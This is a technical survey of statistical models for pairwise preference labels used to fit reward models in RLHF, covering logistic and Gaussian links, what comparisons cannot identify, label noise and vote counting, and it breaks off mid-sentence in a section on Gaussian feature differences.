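# Statistical models of preference comparisons between model outputs in learning from human feedback

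## What a comparison between two responses records

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), written for statisticians, describes the standard recipe in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. Next, they show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the replies to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single number. Last, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher numbers. The second stage uses comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one or assign calibrated scores.

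Each comparison produces a label that carries at most one bit of information. A statistical model of preference comparisons specifies how that label depends on the two responses. With such a model, one can work out what a set of labels implies about the reward, and what cannot be learned about it however many labels one collects.

### From two responses to one vector

A record consists of a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₀, and a label showing which one the annotator preferred. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma"; GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The reason may have been the name it gave, its caution or its length,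 but the label doesn't record which.

To model the choice, one first turns each response into a feature vector φ(x, y), a list of numbers that represents response y to prompt x. These numbers usually come from the last hidden layer of a language model at the final token. Liu and colleagues count 768 of them for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The simplest reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y), where w is the vector of reward weights. Springall took the same approach in 1973, making each item's strength in Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons a linear combination of its features, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recounts.

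Subtract one reward from the other and the two feature vectors collapse into one:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) = w·Δ, where Δ = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₀).

The annotator prefers y₁ with probability F(w·Δ), where Δ is the feature difference, w·Δ is the margin, and F is a link function that turns the margin into a probability. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, require F(t) = 1 − F(−t), so swapping the two responses swaps their probabilities, and a margin of zero gives each response probability 1/2. A logistic F gives the Bradley–Terry model, and the Gaussian cumulative distribution gives the Thurstone model.

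With features φ(x, y₁) = (3, 0.5, 4) and φ(x, y₀) = (2, 1, 4) and weights w = (2, 1, 0.5), the rewards are 8.5 and 7. The feature difference is Δ = (1, −0.5, 0), so the margin is 2 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.5, and the logistic link gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82 that an annotator prefers y₁. Raising the third weight from 0.5 to 50 would increase the rewards to 206.5 and 205, but the margin and the probability would stay the same because the two responses have the same third feature. Labels from a thousand annotators on this pair would therefore give quite a good estimate of the margin, w₁ − 0.5w₂, but they would not determine w₁ and w₂ separately and would provide no information about the third weight.

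### What cancels

Any part of the reward that both responses share cancels in the comparison. Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes no preference probability. In RLHF the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses answer the same prompt. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, write the true reward as a learnable part plus an arbitrary term b(x) that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting one response's reward from the other's removes b(x), whatever its form. Comparisons thus identify a reward only up to a shift.

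The missing shift b(x) doesn't change which policy is best in training (a policy is the language model, seen as a rule for choosing responses). On a given prompt, b(x) adds the same amount to the expected reward of every policy, and the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model doesn't depend on rewards. But reading raw scores as if they had a fixed zero is misleading. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts, pools of candidates or checkpoints of the same model.

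The unit of reward is also a convention. Yao and colleagues divide the margin by a noise scale before applying F. Doubling both the weights and that scale leaves every probability unchanged, so theorists usually fix the scale at 1 and measure rewards in units of label noise. Public reward models use very different units. *reward-lens* (2026) compares two of them and reports typical reward differences of 4 to 10 in one and 0.02 to 0.10 in the other, though both order about 94% of a curated diagnostic set correctly.

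When the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons can leave more than a constant undetermined. If some vector v satisfies v·Δ = 0 for every pair in the data, then w and w + v predict the same probabilities, and more labels on those pairs can't distinguish them. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) handles this by requiring the weights to sum to zero. That is harmless when each response has its own coordinate, because adding the same number to every weight then only shifts all the rewards by a constant. With general features, the requirement can rule out the true weights, as it does for the weights (2, 1, 0.5) in the worked example. It also doesn't help with any other direction that the pairs happen to miss. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the loose but fair practical rule that learned rewards support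 comparisons only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

Researchers can also design pairs so that unwanted differences cancel. Li and colleagues train a reward model for image captions on pairs in which the rejected caption is an edited copy of the original, for example with a red fence changed to a blue one. Both captions have the same author, length and style, so the comparison mostly records the difference in the fence's color. When they instead trained on pairs of human-written and model-written captions, authorship no longer cancelled, and the reward model scored 0.36 on a benchmark where chance is about 0.5.

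When annotators give numerical ratings, one can fit either the ratings or their differences, and Lee and colleagues prove that for linear rewards neither method is always better. Fitting differences removes the bias that b(x) causes, but feature differences can vary less than the raw features do, which makes the estimate noisier.

### Which pair, and which label

Both the sampling of responses and the labeling add randomness to a comparison record. Sampling a prompt and two responses determines the feature difference Δ, whose distribution depends on the prompts and on whatever wrote the responses. An annotator, who may hesitate, misread or have unusual taste, then supplies the label. F models only the label noise, which is the randomness that remains once both responses are fixed. The standard assumption, which *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*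 (2026) states for a logistic F, is that given Δ, each label is an independent draw with probability F(w·Δ).

The terms "Gaussian" and "binomial" can each describe either the labels or the differences Δ. In the Thurstone model, "Gaussian" describes the labels, because F is the Gaussian cumulative distribution. It can also describe an assumption that the vectors Δ follow a multivariate normal distribution. If ten annotators independently label the same pair, the number who prefer y₁ is a binomial count under both the logistic and Gaussian links. But "binomial" is also used for features that take two values, such as whether a response contains code, and then it concerns Δ. One can combine normal differences with logistic labels, or yes/no features with a Gaussian link, and evidence against the assumption about the differences is not evidence against the assumption about the labels, or vice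 versa.

Yao and colleagues treat the pairs as fixed and only the labels as random, so their error bounds do not require Δ to be normally distributed.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show how the fitted reward depends on two sources of randomness in the data: the comparison distribution, which is how often each pair occurs regardless of which response wins, and the probability of each outcome given the pair. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model means matching these outcome probabilities, weighting each pair by its frequency. If some reward in the model class matches all of them, the frequencies affect only how quickly the fit approaches that reward. If no reward does, the frequencies determine which pairs the model fits well and which it fits poorly.

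Many datasets store each comparison as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, with no separate label. Chosen minus rejected equals Δ or −Δ depending on the annotator's choice, so its distribution mixes both kinds of randomness, and a plot of these differences does not show the distribution of the pairs that people saw. For the worked pair, the difference is Δ about 82% of the time and −Δ otherwise, which averages to 0.64Δ. If the order within pairs is random, Δ averages to zero over the dataset, but the chosen-minus-rejected differences still have a positive average margin as long as the labels follow the model.

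### Fitting the weights

Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Write sᵢ = 1 if the annotator of pair i preferred y₁ and sᵢ = −1 otherwise. Then

$$\hat w \;=\; \arg\min_w \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log F(s_i\, w\cdot\Delta_i) \;=\; \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-s_i\, w\cdot\Delta_i}\right),$$

where the second form holds for the logistic link. The summand there is the logistic loss, and the whole problem is logistic regression on feature differences, without an intercept. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the practice, gives the same loss as the standard one for reward models, with a neural network's scores in place of w·φ.

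At a margin of 1.5, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator preferred y₁ and 1.70 if not. A gradient step on each pair moves w in the direction of chosen minus rejected, scaled by the probability that the current weights assign to the opposite label. That probability is 0.18 if the annotator preferred y₁ and 0.82 if not. Li and colleagues show that under a plain squared penalty on the weights, the minimiser is proportional to the average chosen-minus-rejected difference, with each pair weighted by the probability that the fitted reward assigns to the opposite label.

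One experiment tested how much the choice of pairs matters when the labelling rule stays the same. Each pair contained an original caption and an edited copy, and the original was always labelled as better. The researchers divided the pairs by whether CLIP, a model that matches images to text, could detect the edit, and trained a separate reward model on each group. The two models reached similar accuracy on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

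If some w orders every training pair correctly, doubling w lowers the loss, so no finite w minimizes it. This can easily happen with thousands of features. Zhu et al. and Yao et al. cap the length of w for their proofs, while Li et al. add the penalty.

### Weights, rankings and policies

People fit reward models for different ends, and a guarantee for one end may be worth little for another.

Recovering the weights themselves is the most demanding goal, because the differences between compared responses must cover every direction. Most theoretical work uses a weaker criterion. Yao and colleagues measure the squared error in the margins of the compared pairs, averaged over the dataset, which excludes errors in directions the data don't cover.

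Predicting which response wins requires only the sign of the margin, so in the worked example any estimate above zero gets the order right. Accuracy at this task is measured in two ways. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count how often the reward model agrees with labels on fresh pairs, with half credit for ties. Pukdee and colleagues count how often it agrees with the sign of the true margin. If every pair had a margin of 1.5, the true reward would agree with the sign 100% of the time but with the labels only about 82% of the time, because annotators would prefer the response with the lower true reward in about 18% of comparisons.

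Estimating the margins of the compared pairs accurately does not ensure a good policy, because a policy chosen for high fitted reward may favour responses unlike any in the data. Zhu and colleagues measure the shortfall in true reward against the best possible policy. They construct cases in which always picking the response with the highest fitted reward leaves an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 however large the dataset, even though the error in the margins of the compared pairs shrinks towards zero. This can happen in the toy example because the data do not constrain the third weight, so an arbitrary value for that weight can give the highest fitted reward to a response with an unusually large third feature. Their remedy is pessimism, which means marking down responses that the comparisons cover poorly.

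The mismatch can also be favourable, because a policy needs only the best response to come first. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the observation that an imperfect reward can still lead to the correct choice. In practice, ranking accuracy seems only weakly linked to policy quality, at least in the one setting that Li and colleagues studied closely. When they used reward models to select the best of 16 candidate answers, benchmark accuracy didn't predict which reward model would select well. Retraining on the policy's own mistakes cut hallucinations in captions but lowered the score on every reward benchmark.

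### Frozen features and trained features

φ has been fixed so far, but in most real reward models it changes during training. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with a single linear layer that produces the reward, and train the whole network on the comparisons. InstructGPT, the 2022 model on which much of the theory bases its setting, let φ change in this way. Zhu and colleagues and Yao and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that they hold φ fixed for simplicity. *CRISP* (2026) still trains the whole network, fully fine-tuning two Qwen3 models together with their reward layers.

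When the feature map φ is also trained, the differences Δ change during training. The loss is no longer convex, and the distribution of the differences is defined only for a given point in training. Even if φ is frozen after training, the linear theory does not apply to the last layer, because it requires the label noise to be independent of Δ, and the labels have already shaped the features.

How much it matters whether the network is frozen or trained seems to depend on the data. With 8,000 training pairs, *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) reports 62.2% accuracy for a linear layer on frozen features and 66.1% for full training when test pairs resemble the training pairs. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from outside the training distribution, the linear layer does better, 68.8% against 65.1%, though full training can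 overtake it with enough data. Li and colleagues gained 11 points by unfreezing the network on 15,000 curated pairs, but on their edited captions the frozen version did as well as the trained one. They also found that the last hidden layer was never the best source of features. Using an intermediate layer added 5.8 points in their 4-billion-parameter model, so freezing the network still leaves a choice of φ.

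## Choosing a model of the label: logistic, Gaussian or binomial

A reward model needs a link function F to learn from labels. Most developers use the logistic one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* attributes its popularity to mathematical convenience and a better empirical fit than the Gaussian link, but the works it cites for the fit are about rating players of games such as chess.

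### From noise on each response to a link function

Both links follow from the same model of how an annotator chooses. When an annotator reads a response, its utility to them at that moment is the reward plus a random error, U(x, y) = r(x, y) + ε, and they choose the response with the higher utility. They prefer y₁ whenever ε₀ − ε₁ is smaller than the margin, so F is the cumulative distribution function of ε₀ − ε₁.

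For the Bradley–Terry model, let the two errors be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−e^(−t)). Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from this assumption. The calculation is short if one works with T = e^(−U). When ε is standard Gumbel, T has an exponential distribution with rate e^r, like the waiting time for a bus that comes e^r times an hour. A higher utility means a shorter wait, so the comparison becomes a race between two independent waiting times:

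$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = P(T_1 < T_0) = \int_0^\infty e^{r_1} e^{-t e^{r_1}}\, e^{-t e^{r_0}}\, dt = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_0}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_0)}}.$$

Inside the integral, the product of the first two factors is the density of T₁ at time t, and the third factor is the probability that T₀ is later than t.

For the Thurstone model, let the errors be independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. Their difference is Gaussian with standard deviation σ√2, so the annotator prefers y₁ with probability Φ(margin/(σ√2)), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function.

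Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, mention a 1990 model by Stern that connects the logistic and Gaussian links. It replaces the exponential waiting times with gamma-distributed ones, which have an extra shape parameter. A shape of 1 gives the exponential race above, which has the logistic link, and as the shape parameter grows the link approaches the Gaussian one.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton instead attribute all the randomness in the labels to which annotator gets the pair. In their model, each response has a fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator always picks the response with the higher total. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model if the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses has a standard logistic distribution across annotators, and the Thurstone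 model if that distribution is standard Gaussian.

If the biases for three responses are independent Gumbel variables, all three pairwise differences between them are logistic. The bias difference between y₁ and y₃ is the sum of the differences between y₁ and y₂ and between y₂ and y₃. The sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic, but these two differences aren't independent, because both include the bias for y₂.

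Both readings give the same probabilities for a single label. They differ when the same person is asked twice, because people sometimes change their answer if the noise is fresh each time but never do if their biases are fixed. An 82% preference could mean that everyone chooses y₁ 82% of the time, or that 82% of people always choose y₁ and the rest always choose y₀. A developer might well want to treat these cases differently, but one label per pair isn't enough to distinguish them.

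### Where the two links part

The standard Gaussian link is steeper than the logistic one, so comparing them fairly requires a common scale. Dividing the margin by 1.702 before applying Φ keeps the two curves within 0.01 of each other everywhere. At the margin of 1.5 from the worked example, the logistic link gives 0.82 and the rescaled Gaussian link gives 0.81. Telling these apart would take more than ten thousand votes on pairs with exactly that margin.

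The tails are another matter. Call it an upset when the annotator prefers the response with the lower reward.

| Margin | Chance of an upset, logistic | Chance of an upset, rescaled Gaussian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.00021 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 | about 20,000 |

The choice of link affects how strongly the fit responds to labels that contradict the model. Such a label at a margin of 6 adds 6.0 to the loss under the logistic link and 8.5 under the rescaled Gaussian link. Under the logistic link, it moves the weights by at most Δ times the step size, however large the margin. Under the rescaled Gaussian link, it moves them by 2.2 times that amount at a margin of 6 and 3.5 times at a margin of 10, with no upper limit as the margin grows.

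The choice of link matters most for easy pairs with wrong labels. Suppose annotators misclick on one label in a hundred. At a margin of 6, the lower-scoring output then wins about 1.2% of the time, five times as often as the logistic link predicts and nearly sixty times as often as the Gaussian link predicts. Fitting either model will tend to shrink the weights, because smaller weights make these labels more probable. The logistic link handles the errors better, but its tail is still too light.

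A more direct remedy is to put the reversals into the model. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label a reliability a between 0 and 1. If the comparison model assigns probability p to the reported preference, the reported label has probability

a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p).

The model treats a label with reliability 1 as correct, ignores one with reliability 1/2, and reverses one with reliability 0. With a free parameter for each label, the model could fit any set of labels, so a penalty keeps each reliability at exactly 1 unless the fitted model contradicts the label strongly enough.

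They also prove a limit on how well any such method can work. Suppose we know a pair's true margin, and its label has a 50% prior chance of having been reversed. The best possible guess about whether it was reversed is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|margin|), which is 18% at a margin of 1.5 and 0.25% at a margin of 6. Finding every reversed label among n requires margins of order log n, or about 9 for ten thousand labels. The consistency proof for their own estimator assumes that margins grow faster than log n as data accumulate, and it's hard to see why real margins would grow this way.

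The experimental results look better than the theory suggests. Luo and his co-authors flipped 10–30% of the labels, then fine-tuned a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. When training used reliabilities, the win rate didn't fall as the share of flips rose. This method also beat ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so the gain can't come only from undoing the added flips.

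### When the noise depends on the pair

The derivations above used independent errors, but the link function F doesn't require the errors to be independent of each other. Kallus (2025) notes in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that it is enough for the errors not to depend on the prompt or the responses. F is then the distribution of the difference between the errors, whatever that distribution is.

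Errors on two responses to one prompt probably do correlate. An annotator who is in a generous mood or who knows the subject badly will misjudge both in the same direction. If the errors are jointly Gaussian with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the shared part cancels in the subtraction, and their difference has standard deviation

σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

When ρ is the same for every pair, it only changes the scale of the fitted rewards. When ρ varies, pairs with the same margin can have different preference probabilities, so no single F can fit them all. Suppose σ = 1 and two pairs each have a margin of 0.5. If the errors in the first pair are uncorrelated, the annotator prefers the better response 64% of the time. If the second pair consists of two drafts of the same answer, with ρ = 0.9, the annotator prefers the better draft 87% of the time.

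The amount of noise can also vary from response to response. Some answers divide people and others don't. Fang and colleagues therefore predict two numbers for each response, a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and use the probability

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_0^2}}\right).$$

When responses differ in variance, a larger margin in mean reward doesn't guarantee a clearer preference. If responses A, B and C have mean rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1, B beats C almost every time, but A beats C only about 75% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent this. Trained on vote shares, it can represent disagreement only by shrinking the reward difference, so a divisive answer and a mediocre one may get similar rewards.

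#### Why labels can't fix the scale

With this extra flexibility, the labels determine the reward even less fully. Fixed noise sets the unit of reward, but when the noise is learned, the labels can't determine that unit, because multiplying every r and every s by the same positive constant leaves the fraction inside Φ unchanged. If people prefer y₁ 82% of the time, a small margin with little noise explains this as well as a large margin with proportionally more noise.

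If r and s are unrestricted functions, the multiplier can even differ between prompts, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. We could tell whether a response was noisier than its rivals if it appeared in many comparisons, but reward-model datasets typically use each response in only one. The relative noise levels then have to be estimated by assuming that responses with similar features have similar variances.

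Fang and colleagues fix the scale with a second kind of label, which they attach to single responses. Each anchor label records whether a response's utility exceeds a threshold, and there are two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂. Under the Gaussian model, the response passes threshold k with probability qₖ = Φ((r − τₖ)/s). Writing zₖ = Φ⁻¹(qₖ) gives two linear equations in two unknowns, with the solution

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

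For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes the first 93.3% of the time and the second 30.9%. Then z₁ = 1.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so s = 1 and r = 0.5. With only one threshold, we again could not determine r and s separately.

The researchers scored each response with an existing reward model or an LLM judge and put the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of those scores. Each response therefore gets one of three grades (low, middle or high) rather than an observed probability such as 93.3%, and the probabilities have to be estimated by pooling responses with similar features. The grades also come from another model's score, not a fresh draw of some annotator's utility, so the fitted standard deviation s partly reflects how hard that score is to predict from the features.

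Anchoring helped on some measures. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 8,000 MultiPref comparisons, the anchored versions scored between 78% and 82% on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test. The unanchored Gaussian model scored 73.2%, and Bradley–Terry models scored 71.7% with vote shares and 75.9% with majority labels. On PPE-P, another preference benchmark, the Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares scored 59.3% and one of the anchored versions scored 58.2%. The RewardBench gain doesn't show that fixing the scale helped, because the anchors also add information from the outside scorer about which responses are good. The theory is better supported by the fact that the fitted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without anchors and less correlated with them.

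The convergence guarantee is weak with 4,096 features. With enough of both kinds of data, the error shrinks like n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the size of the smaller dataset, α measures how smooth the true functions are, and d is the number of features. For α = 2 and d = 4,096, this rate is about n^(−0.0005).

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces each response's Gaussian with a probability for every rating on a finite scale. The probability that y₁ wins is the probability that a rating drawn for y₁ exceeds an independent rating drawn for y₀. This can represent a response that half the annotators love and half hate, which a Gaussian with a large variance describes poorly. However, comparisons still don't determine the ratings, because moving every response's ratings up by one changes no preference, as long as they stay on the scale. Here too the remedy is outside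 information, in this case labels marking responses as good, normal or bad. The formula also leaves out equal ratings, so the two responses' probabilities of winning add up to less than 1 unless the model rules out ties.

### Counting votes on one pair

Some datasets record several votes for each pair. If each of m annotators prefers y₁ with probability p, the number k of votes for y₁ follows the binomial distribution,

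$$P(k) = \binom{m}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{m-k},$$

provided that the votes are independent and share the same p, whichever link supplies it.

The binomial likelihood counts each vote once, so a pair with thirty votes weighs ten times as much as a pair with three. Fang and colleagues instead use the vote share k/m as a soft label, which gives every pair the same weight.

Taking the majority label changes the link function. At a margin of 1.5, one annotator prefers y₁ 82% of the time, but a majority of five independent annotators does so 95% of the time. A model that treats the majority label as one person's choice would infer a margin of 3.0. The inflation factor is about 1.9 for very small margins and approaches 3 for very large ones. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' finding that majority labels gave larger reward differences and often worse calibration.

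The binomial model can still hold when annotators disagree. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) allows each annotator to have their own probability. As long as each vote comes from a new annotator drawn independently from the population, the vote share is an unbiased estimate of the population's preference, with variance p(1 − p)/m. This is true even if every annotator's opinion is fixed.

What breaks it is anything that the votes on a pair have in common beyond p. Annotators may have discussed the pair or misread the same guideline. If any two votes on the pair have correlation ρ, the variance of the count is

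m·p(1 − p)·(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With five votes and a correlation of 0.2, the last factor is 1.8. Statisticians call this overdispersion. The five votes carry as much information about p as 5/1.8 ≈ 2.8 independent ones, so a likelihood that treats them as five independent votes gives error bars that are too narrow.

Votes can also look correlated when the annotators are independent but the reward model is wrong. Suppose the fitted model gives many pairs a margin of zero, but the annotators' real probabilities on those pairs spread around 1/2 because the features miss something. The beta-binomial model is a convenient way to describe this. It draws p for each pair from a Beta distribution, then draws the votes from a binomial with that p. A Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2 has mean 1/2 and produces a correlation of exactly 0.2. Five votes are then unanimous 21% of the time, compared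 with 6% under a binomial with p = 1/2. In this case, additional votes on a pair still improve the estimate of its p, but each adds less information about the reward weights.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models used as judges, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. Panels of human annotators did roughly twice as well. The judges were classifying sentence pairs for logical entailment, so the correlation may differ for preferences between responses.

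Fitting the overdispersion helps, but only partly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared the binomial and beta-binomial models on simulated judgements that were repeated and correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the binomial model's intervals for a category's prevalence contained the true value 35% of the time, and the beta-binomial model's intervals contained it 75% of the time. The binomial model also underestimated the judges' error rate, and collecting more ratings didn't reduce that bias.

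The Beta parameters can also depend on the item. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) does this for tweets, with five readers voting on whether each tweet contained an argument with an unstated part. Its model can distinguish a tweet that is likely to split readers from one for which the prediction is very uncertain. A model that predicted a single probability would give a value near 1/2 for both. The same likelihood would work for preference votes.

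In some interfaces, annotators grade how much better the preferred response is. Xu and colleagues prove that ignoring these grades and using only which response won can make rankings more accurate. The result depends heavily on their model, which assumes that, for a given winner, the distribution of grades is the same for every margin. "Much better" then carries no more information about the margin than "better", and averaging the grades only adds noise. If annotators say "much better" more often when the margin is large, the grades carry extra information about the margin, and the theorem doesn't apply.

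### Learning without a known link function

Since F can be wrong in all these ways, one could leave it unspecified. Kallus assumes only that the probability of preferring y₁ is some unknown increasing function of the margin. Econometricians call this a single-index model because the two responses affect the probability only through one number, the margin.

A model that allows any increasing link can account for some of the problems above. If annotators reverse a fixed share e of labels at random, the probability F becomes e + (1 − 2e)F, which is still an increasing function of the margin when e is below 1/2. Taking the majority of five labels also changes only the link. The model can't account for response-specific variances or for correlations that differ between pairs, because then two pairs with equal margins can have different probabilities.

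Even with an arbitrary link, rich enough data determine the reward up to a shift and a positive multiplier, not only the order of the margins. Suppose that a distorted reward explained every preference probability as well as the true one. Then the true margins would be some increasing function m of the distorted margins. Under both rewards, the margin of y₁ over y₃ is the sum of the margins of y₁ over y₂ and of y₂ over y₃. So m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are multiplications by a constant. The argument needs prompts with at least three possible responses, and comparisons that cover a continuous range of margins. For a linear reward, such data determine the direction of w but not its length.

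Kallus analyzes three ways to learn a policy under this assumption:

- Fit the best increasing link for each candidate policy and keep the policy with the highest likelihood. This converges to the right policy, but without a known rate, and the loss surface is rough.
- Estimate the link by smoothing the labels against the current margins, then plug it in. Errors in the estimated link have only a second-order effect on the policy.
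- Ignore the link and ask for the correct ranking of the comparisons themselves, so that pairs where y₁ won have larger margins than pairs where it lost.

Ranking is simpler because there is no link to estimate, but it can need more data. For linear rewards, it has a larger variance than the best estimators that also do without a link. In one case with flexible policies that Kallus works out, the guaranteed error shrinks like n^(−1/4) for the smoothing method and n^(−1/12) for ranking, ignoring logarithms. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as much data with smoothing and 4,096 times as much with ranking.

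Zhang and Ying's *Sign-SZPO* uses even less of the information in each label. The algorithm moves the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, collects N comparisons between batches of outputs from the old and new policies, and then moves towards the policy that wins the majority. This requires only that F be increasing and symmetric, with a well-behaved slope that is positive at zero, but the algorithm cannot measure how much better the winner is. The error from using finitely many votes shrinks like N^(−1/4), and it is larger when F is flat near zero, meaning that annotators barely distinguish similar outputs.

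A majority can also favour the wrong policy. A policy that is usually slightly better but occasionally disastrous may win most comparisons despite a lower average reward. Comparing the average quality of large batches of outputs reduces this problem, but people may not be good at judging a whole batch at once.

Methods that assume a logistic link can perform much worse when the true link is different. Kallus simulated 1,000 comparisons at a time and replaced the logistic link with a mixture of two shifted logistic curves, which becomes nearly flat around zero as the shift grows. All the methods did well when the link was truly logistic. As the shift grew, DPO deteriorated, while the smoothing method did best throughout. Ranking also deteriorated, because the version that Kallus could train used a logistic loss in place of the exact ranking criterion. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) used a linear link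 on reinforcement learning tasks and reports large drops for most methods that assumed a logistic one. The researchers chose these links to be unlike the logistic, so performance could drop much less on real people's choices.

A compromise is to fit the noise within a flexible family. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a mixture of three Gaussians, which includes the Thurstone model as a special case and can come close to the logistic link. But its tails are eventually thinner than the logistic's, so it still builds in an assumption about how often the weaker output wins on very easy pairs, where data are scarce and mislabelling does the most damage.

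Sun, Shen and Ton require less than Kallus. They assume only that annotators are more often right when the margin is larger, and argue that a reward model need only put responses in the correct order. The correct order is enough to pick the best of several candidates, but not to compare policies by their average reward. For example, a policy that always earns 1 is worse than one that earns 3 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, since the second averages 1.2. Taking the square root of every reward preserves the order of all responses, but the first policy still averages 1 while the second drops to 0.69.

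## Choosing a model of the feature differences: Gaussian, bounded or binary

Maximum likelihood requires a link function but not a distribution for the feature difference Δ, because the loss uses only the differences in the dataset. A model of Δ helps answer questions about pairs that nobody has labelled yet, such as how often annotators will have to choose between nearly equal responses, or whether a planned dataset will cover the directions that matter. With stronger assumptions, we can answer more of these questions, but real responses are more likely to violate them.

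### Fixed or bounded differences

Yao and colleagues make only weak assumptions. They treat the pairs as fixed, require that no two feature vectors lie more than L apart, and cap the length of w at B, so no margin can exceed BL. The cap matters because a label on a very easy pair gives little information about its margin. Under the logistic link, the Fisher information from one label is F(1 − F), which is 0.20 at a margin of 1 but only 0.000045 at a margin of 10. The error bounds depend on the worst case in the allowed range, so they weaken quickly as BL grows.

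Any finite dataset satisfies some bound, but it may be too loose to be useful. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, measured last-layer embeddings of short statements in Llama-3.1-8B and found nearly constant lengths, averaging 139.6 with a standard deviation of about 1. Two vectors of that length can be up to 279 apart. Dividing every feature by 279 doesn't help, because the size of the margins is what matters. The weights would have to be 279 times longer to give the same rewards, and BL would stay the same.

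*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) bounds the margins more directly. It assumes that features lie between 0 and 1 and that weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Every coordinate of Δ then lies between −1 and 1, and so does the margin. With standard logistic noise, no response could win more than 73% of its comparisons, so modelling stronger preferences requires less noise.

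Bounding the feature differences doesn't guarantee that they cover every direction, since a dataset whose pairs differ only in length satisfies the bounds. Assuming that the pairs are independent draws from an unknown distribution helps with predictions about new pairs from the same source, but not with directions in which pairs from that source never differ.

If the features also have a continuous distribution, coverage requires almost no further assumptions. One of Yao and colleagues' results requires the differences to have full rank on every small set of features, and they note that features with a density satisfy this with probability 1. Yes/no features often fail to meet this requirement. If a feature appears in one response in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that it never differs in a dataset of 500 independent pairs, and the labels then provide no information about its weight.

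### Gaussian differences

Suppose that the features of a response to a given prompt follow N(μ, Σ), the multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and that the two responses are independent. The means cancel and the covariances add, so

Δ ~ N(0, 2Σ).

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses only part of this assumption. It draws the two alternatives independently from the same distribution, which need not be Gaussian.

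With Gaussian features, the margin is also Gaussian, with variance 2wᵀΣw. This variance alone determines the mix of easy and hard pairs. If the margin has a standard deviation of 2, about 20% of pairs have margins within 0.5 of zero and 13% have margins larger than 3 in absolute value.

A Gaussian Δ also makes it possible to learn the direction of w without knowing the link function. To see why, split Δ into a part proportional to the margin and a remainder:

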